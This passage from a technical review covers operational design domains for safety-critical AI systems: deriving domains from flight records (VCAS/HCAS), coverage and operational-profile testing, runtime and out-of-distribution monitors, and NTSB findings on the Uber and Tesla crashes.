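| Shape | Overlap, kernel-based method | Overlap, convex hull | Average distance of wrongly accepted points from the true boundary (method / hull) |
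|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.892 | 0.898 | 0.144 / 0.358 |
| Two discs | 0.855 | 0.488 | 0.107 / 1.043 |
| Banana | 0.775 | 0.338 | 0.113 / 1.311 |

The hull does badly on the banana because it fills in the whole inside of the curve. On the ring it scores slightly better than the kernel-based method, since the hole takes up only a sixteenth of the full disc and including it reduces the overlap only a little. However, the kernel-based method errs mostly in a thin strip along the edge, while the hull accepts the middle of the hole, where there are no data. If the hole represented a dangerous combination of speed and altitude, an engineer would much prefer the kernel-based method's errors.

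Much of the case for using data depends on relations between parameters, but the results for these relations are weaker. The researchers tested narrow bands at different angles. With 1,000 anchors, the overlap was 0.916 for a band parallel to an axis, 0.808 for one at 45 degrees, and 0.744 for a steeper one. The kernels cannot tilt, so they follow a sloping relation less closely. With only 100 anchors, the overlap for the 45-degree band was 0.187, and kernels that could tilt would have raised it only to 0.261. The shortage of data therefore mattered more than the shape of the kernel.

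### Five parameters instead of two

At a threshold of 0.5, the method accepted 86.4% of the conditions outside the true five-parameter domain. The overlap between the derived domain and the true one was below 0.03.

This happens because small contributions from many anchors add up. With 1,000 anchors, the widest kernels are √(ln 1,000) ≈ 2.6 times as wide as the typical gap between neighbouring anchors. Making a circle 2.6 times as wide increases its area about sevenfold, but making a five-dimensional ball 2.6 times as wide increases its volume about 126-fold, so each condition lies within reach of far more anchors. Even far from the data, the total can exceed 0.5.

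The ranking is still usable, with a score of 0.856, so a better threshold corrects most of the errors. In separate tests on the cut square, the ring and the five-parameter domain, Christensen and colleagues set the threshold from held-out records. With a target of 1% for wrongly excluded conditions, the method excluded 0.6% to 1.1% of the conditions inside the domain, and with a target of 10% it excluded 9.9% to 10.4%. Across all these tests, it rejected 93.6% to 99.8% of the conditions outside the domain.

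In the five-parameter case, the useful affinity thresholds all lie very close to 1. A monitoring engineer who sets the threshold at a round number such as 0.5 or 0.9 could end up with a domain that excludes almost nothing. An affinity of 0.5 does not mean that a condition is half in the domain or has an even chance of belonging to it.

Narrower kernels also help. When the researchers made the widest kernels only as wide as one typical gap, the overlap at 0.5 rose to as much as 0.591. They also tried shrinking the kernels according to the number of parameters, which brought the overlap to between 0.22 and 0.29 but worsened the result for the ring when there were only 100 anchors. They leave the right formula to future work. Five parameters is few compared with the 16 attributes in the domain that Werner and colleagues wrote for VCAS.

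### Collision-avoidance records

For the aviation test, the researchers used 622,110 distinct recorded states for VCAS and 385,925 for HCAS. They compared each computed domain with the known ranges on a million test conditions. Half were spread evenly over the known ranges plus a 10% margin, and the other half were recorded states with small random changes. The calibrated threshold allowed the method to exclude 10% of valid conditions.

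| | VCAS | HCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Test conditions inside the known domain | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| Precision at every threshold | Above 0.999 | Above 0.99 |
| Recall at the lowest threshold tested | 0.633 | 0.655 |
| Recall at the calibrated threshold | 0.592 | 0.461 |

At the calibrated thresholds, the method misses about 40% of the valid test conditions for VCAS and more than half for HCAS. Christensen and colleagues attribute these misses to the recorded data, which contain no states from large parts of the known domain. Lowering the threshold almost to zero barely improves the VCAS result, which fits that explanation, because a kernel cannot support conditions far from every record.

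The gap is probably larger than the recall figures suggest. For VCAS, the method correctly accepted 49.9% of all the test conditions (63.3% of the 78.9%), and half of the test conditions lay right beside recorded states. Most likely, the method accepted nearly all of that half and almost none of the evenly spread conditions. If so, the computed domain fills only a small part of the known one. The low coverage that Stefani and colleagues found in their own VCAS simulations also suggests this.

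High precision is weaker evidence of a match than it seems. In the known domains, each parameter has a range and no relation restricts the combinations, so every condition within the ranges counts as correct. The method loses precision only if the derived domain extends beyond those ranges, and a domain consisting of one valid record would have perfect precision. The researchers also used the known ranges to rescale the parameters before computing the domain, and engineers working on a legacy system without an ODD would not have them.

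A legacy system also has no reference domain for measuring recall. Engineers might instead compare the domains that several algorithms produce. Although repeating the same calculation gives the same domain, another reasonable algorithm could give a very different one. The researchers fitted seven other regions to the same records, using methods such as clustering and density estimation. At the lowest threshold, the overlap between the kernel-based domain and these regions ranged from 0.25 to 0.79 for VCAS and from 0.17 to 0.76 for HCAS.

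Wrongly excluded conditions would cause a monitor to report that the aircraft had left the domain when it had not. VCAS issues an advisory every second, so a 10% budget allows an average of four such false reports over a 40-second encounter, and pilots might learn to ignore the monitor. A 1% budget would cut this to less than one false report every two encounters, but it would require a lower threshold, which also lets in more conditions from outside the domain.

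### Common conditions and safe conditions

Even a perfect match would not show that the system is safe inside the boundary. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the records do not show which conditions were safe. Because the algorithm merges repeated records, a single occurrence is enough to include a condition in the domain.

Suppose an airline's records include one approach in which the crew descended much too fast but landed without damage. Unless somebody labels that approach as out-of-domain, its steepest moment becomes an anchor with an affinity of 1. A routine approach to an airport 2,000 feet higher than any in the records may fall outside the derived domain, even though the aircraft could fly it safely.

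Labelling the conditions that led to accidents would catch only some of the dangerous ones. If a condition causes an accident once in 1,000 occurrences and appears 200 times in the records, the chance that none of those occurrences ended in an accident is

0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

so in about four cases out of five, the records would give no sign of the danger. Yet a risk of one in a thousand would be far too high for an airliner.

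Safety also depends on how the system responds to each condition, and the recorded inputs do not include those responses. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) examined this for VCAS in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. They started from an existing proof of which advisories keep two aircraft apart, then used verification software to check whether the networks ever break those rules. The check covered intruders in level flight up to 8,000 feet above or below, with 6 to 40 seconds left, but excluded cases where the network advises "clear of conflict".

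The networks were safe when the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend". Teuber and colleagues also checked six other previous advisories, and for these they found thousands of regions where the network's advice can lead to an avoidable near collision. In one example, the system tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute and then to descend at the same rate, and six seconds later the aircraft are too close.

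All these encounters lie within the original ranges of VCAS, so a domain that matched those ranges perfectly would contain them. Nobody has reported how many fall inside the smaller domain that DLR computed. Adding a safety net, as Christensen and colleagues did in their other study, would make the system agree with its table at every grid point, but it would not show whether the table's advice keeps the aircraft apart.

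The same problem affects systems that learn from examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes the region a model has learned as only an approximation of its ODD, so some conditions inside the ODD are unfamiliar to the model. Computing the ODD from the model's own training data would make the two regions match more closely, but it would not show that the model gives the right answer in familiar conditions.

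### The excluded region

Engineers can correct some of this by telling the method what to leave out. To test that, Christensen and colleagues excluded VCAS encounters with at most 300 feet of vertical separation between the aircraft and at most 8 seconds left. This region held 62,192 records, about one in ten. The researchers took 20,000 anchors from the remaining records and measured how often each method wrongly accepted new conditions from the excluded region.

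| Method | Share of excluded conditions wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
| Convex hull | 0.547 |
| Kernel-based method, without out-of-domain samples | 0.042 |
| Kernel-based method, with out-of-domain samples | 0.0055 |

The hull accepted more than half of the region because records lie on either side of it. The kernel-based method excluded most of it. When the researchers also supplied the 62,192 records as out-of-domain samples, the algorithm shrank 235 of the 20,000 kernels in 4,389 steps, and wrongful acceptance fell by a further 87%.

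This is the best result in the paper. The algorithm can keep a danger outside the boundary, but somebody has to recognise the danger first. Even for the figure of 0.042, the researchers had first removed every record in the region from the pool of anchors. Otherwise, those records could have been chosen as anchors, and the affinity at each chosen record would have been 1.

An expert who can describe the region as precisely as the researchers did could more simply write a rule that excludes all encounters within 300 feet and 8 seconds, with no kernels to adjust. Labelled samples are more useful when engineers know the danger only from examples, such as a series of failed tests whose common cause they have not found.

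In that situation they will rarely have 62,192 examples. The researchers tried 10, 100 and 1,000 out-of-domain samples on the cut square and the ring. In all 72 configurations, the algorithm brought the affinity at every sample below the chosen limit. This adjustment removed at most 5% of the valid conditions that had been inside the domain. But because the limit applies only at the samples, ten failed tests may leave the affinity unchanged across most of a dangerous region.

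The choice of region was also artificial. A collision-avoidance system that stopped working when another aircraft was 300 feet away would be unavailable when the pilot needed it most. In a real project, engineers would more likely try to improve the system in that region, or add a fallback, than exclude the region from the operating domain.

### Conditions that nobody recorded

Labels cannot help when the recordings lack the parameter that makes a condition dangerous. The affinity depends only on the recorded values, so two situations with the same values get the same score even if they differ in other ways. Kaakai and colleagues call such a case a novelty when it arises in a domain written by experts. The boundary of a data-derived domain cannot include a condition that nobody recorded.

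VCAS, for example, has no input for the pilot's reaction time. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) found that safety is no longer guaranteed if pilots can take up to three seconds to respond. Suppose the pilot's aircraft is slightly below the intruder and VCAS advises a descent. The pilot reacts slowly and keeps climbing, which takes the aircraft above the intruder. VCAS then advises a climb, but the pilot has just begun to follow the earlier advice and descends towards the intruder.

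An encounter with a quick pilot and one with a slow pilot can start with the same altitude, vertical rates, time left and previous advisory, so the data-derived domain must include both or exclude both. If somebody labelled the slow pilot's encounter as out-of-domain, the algorithm would exclude the quick pilot's as well.

Engineers could start recording reaction times once they suspected that these mattered, but the records would still have to contain enough variation. The intruder's vertical rate, for example, never varied in the DLR records, yet it matters. When Teuber and colleagues looked at intruders that were climbing or descending, they found unsafe advice even after "do not climb" and "do not descend", the two cases they had proved safe for level flight.

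Recordings also tend to omit measurement errors, since a log contains the sensor's reading but not how far it was from the true value. Julian and Kochenderfer could not verify that their horizontal system was safe once they allowed for such errors, because the network might keep switching between strong left and strong right turns until the aircraft came too close.

On the road, the missing parameter may be something a driver would notice immediately. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) used a Tesla's front camera to film a parked car with its emergency lights off and then flashing. They ran the video through widely used object detectors. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence that they saw a car stayed above 0.9. With the lights flashing, it fluctuated, and in three detectors it dropped below 0.4. A real system might fail to detect the car in those frames. The effect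 was strongest in the dark.

A carmaker that logs speed, weather, road type and time of day would record the two halves of that video as the same condition. Feldman and colleagues began their study after 16 crashes in which Teslas on autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. They had no access to Tesla's detector and cannot say whether this effect caused the crashes.

Recording more factors reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) studied a model that looks for enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. Their dataset has more than 200,000 images, each described by over 80 factors, including the patient's age, other illnesses and the direction of the X-ray. When they grouped the test images by these factors, the model's accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. They then had an algorithm group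 the images by the model's predictions and by visual features, and accuracy across the resulting 15 groups ranged from 0.61 to 0.92.

Pacemakers were a defining feature of one of the worst groups, which had an accuracy of 0.76. The dataset's description does not list pacemakers separately, and the researchers found the connection only because someone else had labelled them in 200 of the test images. Pacemakers may not be the cause of the errors, because the group had other features in common too. Some of the variation in accuracy between groups also comes from differences in how common enlarged hearts are.

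Two other groups are more troubling because nobody can yet explain why the model performs so differently on them. Both contain many images with tubes and other medical devices, and their recorded factors are similar, but the model found 39% of the enlarged hearts in one and only 15% in the other. They presumably differ in something that none of the 80 factors captures. A domain written or computed in terms of those factors would treat the two groups almost identically.

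The study also suggests a way to look for missing parameters. If a model performs very differently on conditions with similar recorded values, engineers can inspect those cases for other differences. This requires a trained model and plenty of test data, so it can improve a domain only late in development.

### Shifted data, wrong labels and images

Christensen and colleagues tested the kernel-based method on conditions drawn from the same sources as the anchors, so they did not measure how far its rate of wrongful exclusion drifts from its target when operations change. A rise in rejected conditions might alert an airline to such a change, but only if the change affects a recorded parameter.

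They did not test wrong labels either. If one in 1,000 of the VCAS anchors were actually out-of-domain, there would be about 620 small patches of false support, each with an affinity of 1 at its centre. A valid record wrongly labelled as out-of-domain would shrink the kernels around it. Density estimation is less sensitive to a single error, because one bad record among thousands adds little to the total. The kernel-based method lacks this protection because it is designed to keep rare but valid conditions.

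Images are the largest gap in the testing, because the synthetic tests stop at twelve parameters and a camera image may have a million pixel values. Engineers could compute the domain from a short description of each image, such as the sun's angle and the distance to the runway, but the boundary would again depend on whether that description includes whatever causes the network's errors. They could also use a second neural network to condense each image into a few numbers, but Christensen and colleagues decided against using neural networks to detect unfamiliar conditions, because such a network would need its own training, safety argument and ODD.

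## Whether tests can cover a whole domain

Engineers have to show that a system is safe inside its operating domain, wherever they draw the boundary. The domain can contain far more combinations of conditions than anyone could test, whether experts wrote it or it was computed from recordings.

### Complete and representative test data

Under objective DM-08 of EASA's 2024 concept paper, developers revisit the domain and the datasets after training and checking a model. They confirm that they identified the inputs correctly, reassess the ODD, and check that the test data cover all of it "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". EASA gives no figure for the necessary level.

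Test data are complete if they include every kind of condition in the domain, and representative if each kind occurs about as often as it will in operation. These aims can conflict. If one landing in 1,000 takes place in snow, a representative set of 5,000 landings has about five in snow, too few to tell whether a runway detector works in those conditions. Adding 500 snow landings would help, but would make snow about ninety times as common in the test set as in operation.

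EASA suggests checking completeness by dividing the space of conditions into boxes. Developers split each operating parameter into intervals, as finely as that parameter requires, and count the data points in each box. EASA gives this as one example among several methods and expects the assessment to need a lot of expert judgement.

Boxes are at least easy to count. Stefani and colleagues review some alternatives. One draws a convex hull around the test points, but doesn't measure how densely they fill it. Another draws a ball around each point and adds up the volumes, which can give a coverage above 100%.

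The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of parameters, which makes it hard to test them all. With ten intervals per parameter, n parameters give 10ⁿ boxes, which is 100,000 for five parameters and ten billion for ten. At one simulated test per second, testing each box once would take a little over a day for five parameters and about 317 years for ten.

EASA sets a lower requirement in one place, the evaluation of a trained model's performance. There it asks for "coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters", which presumably means that every interval of one parameter occurs with every interval of each other parameter in at least one test. This takes far fewer tests than covering every full combination. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) gives an example with ten parameters that have two values each, where six tests include every pair of values, compared with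 1,024 tests for every full combination.

Tests that cover every pair of conditions can still miss dangers that depend on three at once. If each parameter is divided into ten intervals, any three parameters have 1,000 combinations, and 200 tests can include at most a fifth of them. In VCAS, whether two aircraft are about to collide depends on at least their relative altitude, their vertical rates and the time left.

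### Reducing the number of boxes

Stefani and colleagues want a test in every box that matters, so they first try to reduce the number of boxes. Their method has five steps.

1. Grouping. Engineers merge parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and the intensity of precipitation. They then check that merging has not hidden a difference that affects safety.
2. Dependencies. They work out which parameters restrict each other, and whether the relation follows from physics or has to come from data.
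3. Constraints. They remove combinations that cannot occur or cannot cause harm. If a relation is only statistical, they can remove very unlikely combinations, provided the certification authority accepts this.
4. Intervals. They divide the remaining space into boxes, using narrower intervals where a parameter has more influence on safety.
5. Coverage. A box counts as covered if at least one test falls inside it. The coverage ratio is

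r = required boxes with a test / required boxes

and has to reach 1. Until it does, the list of empty boxes tells engineers what to test next.

VCAS has so few parameters that the researchers skipped the grouping step. They used 100 intervals for relative altitude, each 30 feet or slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320. Each aircraft's vertical rate got 32 intervals, the time left got 60, and there are nine previous advisories:

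100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 boxes

The intruder flies level in their scenarios, so they needed only one interval for its vertical rate. They also treated all nine previous advisories as one. These two simplifications left 192,000 boxes. They then applied two physical rules. The first limits relative altitude, excluding intruders too far above or below to reach in the time left. The second excludes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. The second rule alone removes half the boxes, and the altitude limit removes about a fifth of the rest, for a total cut of about 60%, to 76,416.

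The 1.97 million rows from the researchers' earlier simulations reached only 6,455 of the 192,000 boxes, an average of about 300 rows per box reached. The rules then excluded more than two-thirds of these boxes, and coverage fell from 3.4% to 2.6%. They also excluded many untested boxes, reducing the number still without a test from 185,545 to 74,415. A script lists the remaining untested boxes, and engineers can convert each one back into an altitude, a vertical rate and a time to simulate. The researchers have not yet filled these gaps because their aim was to demonstrate the procedure.

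The paper states that its reductions discard no combination that matters for safety. That is convincing for the altitude limit, which allows for the fastest climb or descent in the domain. The rule about aircraft moving apart is harder to defend, because the advice under test can bring them back together. For example, the rule excludes from the required tests an encounter in which one's own aircraft is 500 feet above the intruder and climbing, with 25 seconds left. If the network wrongly advises a descent at 1,500 feet per minute and the aircraft takes five seconds to reverse, it descends 500 feet in the remaining 20 seconds and reaches the intruder's altitude.

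Merging the previous advisories is also risky. The researchers merged them because the previous advisory does not affect the geometry of an encounter. But the original VCAS has a separate network for each previous advisory, so a test in which the previous advisory was "do not climb" never runs the network for "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". The "do not climb" network is one of the two that Teuber and colleagues proved safe for level intruders, but the network for "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" has 34,658 regions of unsafe advice. Counting the advisories separately would raise the number of required boxes to 687,744.

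The coverage ratio also depends on how wide the intervals are. Halving the width for the three remaining parameters would give eight times as many boxes, and the same tests would cover a smaller share of them. Stefani and colleagues chose the intervals using expert judgement and assumed that every part of a parameter's range was equally critical. They have not yet tried the method on a domain with many parameters, where grouping would matter most. The method also does not handle purely categorical parameters, such as types of airspace.

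### Testing in proportion to expected use

Full coverage gives a box that aircraft enter every day the same weight as one they may never enter. In operational testing, which *DeepSample* (2024) traces to earlier work on software reliability, engineers instead estimate how often each condition will occur (the operational profile) and draw their tests in those proportions.

*Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the best reason for testing according to the operational profile, which is that testers who ignore it are likely to spend their budget on failures that users will hardly ever meet. If one fault affects one encounter in 100 and another affects one in a million, a tester guided only by a coverage ratio has no reason to look for the first fault before the second, even though fixing the first would prevent 10,000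 times as many failures.

Sampling also avoids the growth in boxes. Wiesbrock gives a formula for the number of tests needed to show that a failure rate is below a limit p₀ when engineers expect the true rate to be p:

n ≥ (z₁ √(p(1 − p)) + z₂ √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

Here z₁ and z₂ depend on the accepted risks of rejecting a good system and of passing a bad one, and both are 1.645 when each risk is 5%. If the limit is a failure rate of 1% and engineers expect 0.5%, they need about 3,100 tests, whether the domain has five parameters or fifty. A stricter limit requires more tests. If the limit is one failure in 100 million and engineers again expect half that rate, they need about 3 billion.

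Operational testing can easily miss rare conditions. If a condition occurs in one encounter out of 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 encounters has about a 90% chance of not including it, whereas full coverage would require at least one test of it. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) notes that testers look for faults everywhere partly because they need to find rare bugs in highly reliable systems, and partly because they often have no precise operational profile. Operating records can supply a profile, but *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) warns that such records may contain few examples of important kinds of task. For collision avoidance, the important tasks are the rare encounters that the system is built to handle.

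A probabilistic model of the domain, such as the one Wiesbrock proposes, is one way to write down the profile. Its main advantage is that reviewers can see and dispute the assumed frequencies. Engineers can also use the model to correct old test results. Suppose a pedestrian detector succeeded in 99% of 900 daytime tests and 90% of 100 night-time tests, or 98.1% overall. If the model puts half of all driving at night, the corrected figure is 94.5%. A condition with no tests has no result to weight, so even a frequency-based approach needs some coverage.

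An average can also hide a group for which the system works badly. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a train's detector is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average roughly meets the limit, even though the detector misses people with dark skin twice as often as the limit allows. Wiesbrock proposes testing each group separately against the same limit.

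Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, keep the boxes and add the frequencies. They divide the ODD into situations such as "rain, high wind, night", which resemble micro-ODDs, and estimate a failure rate for each. In essence, the overall rate is then

P(failure) = Σ P(situation) × P(failure in that situation)

They applied this to an object detector trained on driving images and compared the result with a single failure rate for all situations. The single rate hid situations in which the detector did badly or had hardly any data. Their method seems a better basis for a safety argument than either coverage or an average alone, although it still depends on someone choosing situations within which the failure rate is roughly constant.

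### Why one passed test does not make a box safe

A coverage ratio of 1 would mean that every required box had a test, but the system could have failed those tests, since a box counts as covered whatever the result. Stefani and colleagues call coverage "necessary but not sufficient" for safety.

A single passing test doesn't show that the network gives good advice throughout a box. A VCAS box spans 30 feet of altitude, 200 feet per minute of vertical rate and one second of time, and the network may switch from one advisory to another within it. If the network gives bad advice in 1% of the box, a single random test will pass 99 times out of 100. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 random tests without a failure. Doing this for all 76,416 boxes would take about 23 million tests.

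Herd and colleagues have a simple measure of how little one test establishes. For a claim that is either true or false, the uncertainty after n tests is typically

u = 2 / (n + 2)

With no tests it is 1, after one test it is 0.67, and only after 98 tests does it fall to 0.02.

More tests may not help if a failure depends on a sequence of events, because a box describes a single moment. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer a simulated Zeppelin around obstacles in random gusts. The Zeppelin flew for 30,000 time steps without a crash. Using verification software, they then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The failures required particular sequences of gusts, which the random wind hardly ever produced.

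Such software can examine every input in a region, so it can answer questions that sampling cannot. For VCAS with level intruders, the analysis took between 17 minutes and five and a half hours per network. But the largest networks that Teuber and colleagues had verified contained 270 neurons of the relevant type, far fewer than a camera-based detector has. For larger networks, *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) proposes a compromise that combines how often inputs from each region occur with evidence of how well the network withstands small changes to its inputs. If an answer stays correct under such changes, it is evidence about nearby conditions as well as the one tested.

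### Checking a domain against its own data

Engineers can also use coverage to find mistakes in the domain. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures that De Gelder and co-authors developed for automated vehicles. The first is the share of the domain that the recordings cover, so a low score points to conditions that nobody has recorded. The second is the share of the recordings that the list of scenario types covers, and a low score suggests that events are missing from the list.

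Both scores lose most of their value if the domain is defined from the same recordings, since the domain and the recordings will then largely match, whatever both leave out. New recordings would be a fairer check. EASA already wants the test data for safety-related applications to share no points with the training data, and the same reasoning applies to the data that define the domain. But new recordings from the same operation will probably omit whatever operators have always avoided. Old records may also lack the detail needed to judge how the system performed. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider logs that show when a safety monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. They find that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors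 try to use them cautiously.

A domain specified in advance gives engineers something to compare the data with. In the VCAS study, the researchers could identify 74,415 empty boxes because they chose the ranges separately from the rows they were checking. The boxes cover only the parameters they chose, so none represents a slow pilot. Engineers who start from old data have no such ranges, so to find out whether their domain is complete, they need a separate account of where the system has to work, such as ranges derived from its intended use.

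## Whether a system can tell that it has left its domain

An operating domain protects people only if something stops the system, or warns whoever can take over, when conditions move outside the domain. A runtime monitor has to detect when this happens, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* notes is difficult in complex environments. A monitor needs four parts.

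The automated car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had all four for its geographical limits. Uber allowed the car to drive itself only on routes the company had mapped in advance. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how this limit worked.

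1. Measured parameters. A laser scanner (lidar) and other sensors recorded the surroundings and the car's motion.
2. Membership test. Software compared these measurements with the map to confirm that the car was on a mapped route. The operator could not switch on automated driving anywhere else.
3. Warning zone. As the car approached the end of the mapped area, a sound alerted the operator to take over.
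4. Fallback. If the operator did nothing, the car sounded a second alert at the boundary and gradually slowed down.

The edge of a map is fixed, so the car could warn the driver early. When a sensor failed, the alert came only as the automation disengaged. Weather can change almost as suddenly. A car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres per second, so if the driver needs five seconds to take over, the monitor has to detect a fog bank 140 metres before the car enters it.

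The right fallback depends on the vehicle. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so a pilot or another system must take over.

Engineers must also decide how to treat brief exits, a question that Ryan and McDermid leave open. Suppose each reading has a 10% chance of falsely indicating an exit. If the monitor waits for three such readings in a row, the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.1%, provided the readings are independent. Readings taken a second apart usually resemble each other, so the real improvement is smaller. Waiting for the third reading also delays every genuine warning by two seconds.

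### What each kind of domain lets a monitor check

A domain specified in advance gives the monitor rules to apply. Engineers can read these rules and verify the software that checks them, which helps with certification. But the conditions in the rules can be difficult to measure. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) defines heavy rain, for a car that parks itself, as 7.7 mm per hour or more. The sensor that controls a car's wipers detects drops on the windscreen, not millimetres per hour.

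*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* defines an ODD for a network that finds the runway in aircraft camera images. The ODD requires clear weather, daylight, and a fully visible runway with distinctive markings. The aircraft must also be inside the "landing cone" of exactly one runway. The cone limits the aircraft's distance, direction and tilt. The monitor could check only the cone, because the dataset had no information about weather or lighting. If fog hid the runway while the aircraft was inside the cone, the monitor would raise no alarm.

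Torens and Gupta (2025), in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, describe work at DLR on building monitors from an ODD in ASAM's OpenODD format. They plan to test the monitors in a simulator that can add rain, snow and fog at the edges of the domain. Building monitors this way would reduce the work of turning an ODD into software, but the aircraft would still need sensors for each condition.

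A data-derived domain makes measurement easier because every parameter comes from a recording. The monitor can calculate an affinity score for any state that the same sensors measure, and engineers can set one threshold for a warning and a lower one for the fallback. But a low score does not show why the recordings lack a condition, so the monitor cannot distinguish a harmless gap, such as an unusually cold but dry day, from a dangerous one, such as black ice.

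A written exclusion usually comes with a reason, which helps engineers choose the response. They could therefore use written rules for the hazards they know about and treat a low affinity as a general warning.

### Detectors that read the model's inputs or internal signals

Other monitors examine the data that enter the network or the signals inside it. Many of them are out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, which look for inputs unlike the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance* uses traffic signs to show how these differ from domain monitors. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but the network may have seen too few examples to learn it. An OOD detector could flag the rare sign, but a monitor that checks only the written domain could not.

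The runway study compared three monitors on the same network. The researchers started with 12,212 synthetic images made with Google Earth Studio. Only 64% were inside the landing cone, so a domain computed from the whole set would have been wider than the engineers wanted. The researchers removed the images outside the cone, trained the network on 22 runways, and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, marked something else, or placed its box too inaccurately.

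One monitor checked the landing cone. Another measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, visual complexity and amount of edges, and rejected images with extreme values. The last recorded the ranges of the signals near the network's output during correct detections, and rejected images whose signals fell outside them. The first three columns of figures below are shares of all test images, and the last column is calculated from them.

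| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Share of rejected images that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | – |
| Landing cone | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal signals | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the three monitors caught about half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images. The network would have been wrong on about 20% of images rejected at random, so the landing-cone and image-property monitors did little better than chance at finding errors. The monitor of internal signals was clearly the most selective. The network was still wrong on about 18% of the images that passed all three monitors.

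The landing-cone monitor should be judged by a different standard, because it is meant to reject conditions that nobody has shown to be safe, even if the network handles them well. The network was wrong on 22% of images outside the cone and 20% of those inside, although all its training images came from inside. This result still supports Ryan and McDermid's view that a model's written domain can differ from its actual one.

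The researchers then blurred the images, brightened them, or added fog or noise. The landing-cone monitor could not detect these changes because the aircraft's position stayed the same. The image-property monitor rejected every image with the strongest defocus blur, where the network was wrong 62% of the time. In medium fog it caught most of the errors, but 59% of all images were rejected despite the network being correct on them. Under medium frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 39% of images, and the image-property and internal-signal monitors together missed errors on 28% of all images. Under the heaviest noise, the internal-signal monitor missed nearly all the errors.

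The study concludes that such monitors still reject too many good results for safety-critical use. Its detectors were deliberately simple and judged each image separately. On a real approach, a monitor could combine many images of the same runway, which might reduce both kinds of mistake.

More sophisticated detectors may not solve the problem. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a network trained only on familiar classes often lacks the information needed to recognise unfamiliar ones. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A common detector based on the network's internal signals scored 0.537 at separating the dogs from the familiar classes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The training task did not require the features that distinguish a dog from a cat, so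 the network had not learned them.

Li and colleagues also tested larger image classifiers under unrealistically favourable conditions, training a simple detector on the classifiers' internal signals for both familiar and unfamiliar images. The detector still could not clearly separate the two in difficult datasets. Detectors that use the network's confidence can also fail because a network can be unsure which familiar label fits an ordinary image and confident about a wrong label for a strange one. These experiments suggest that a monitor needs information from outside the network it checks, but they concern image classification and do not give an error rate for runway detection.

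### Autopilot outside its intended conditions

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Tesla told owners that it was for highways with a centre divider, clear lane markings and no cross traffic. Yet the software let drivers switch it on almost anywhere it could detect lane markings, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020).

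In March 2019, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot in Delray Beach, Florida, died when his car hit a lorry crossing the highway at a private driveway. More than 34 roads and driveways joined the highway in the five-mile area around the crash. The NTSB found that the location was "clearly outside" Autopilot's ODD. After a similar death in Williston, Florida, in 2016, it had recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Five manufacturers described steps they were taking, but Tesla did not respond.

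Tesla argued that ODD limits did not apply to a driver-assistance system because the driver decides where to use it. It also argued that Autopilot was safe on undivided roads too if the driver paid attention. The NTSB replied that people are poor at supervising automation for long periods, so misuse was foreseeable, and noted that such systems could already identify the kind of road they were on.

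The Delray Beach crash therefore involved a failure to enforce a domain. Tesla had specified the relevant limit and its cars could measure it, but the system had no fallback tied to it. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* gives the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention, and lists Tesla's failure to limit the system's use as a contributing factor.

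### A death inside the domain

The Uber car in Tempe was on a mapped route when it killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's operating domain excluded highways, speeds above 45 mph, heavy rain and snow, but not darkness. The car was travelling at no more than 45 mph on a dry, lit street at night, so every stated condition held and even a perfect monitor of that domain would have raised no alarm.

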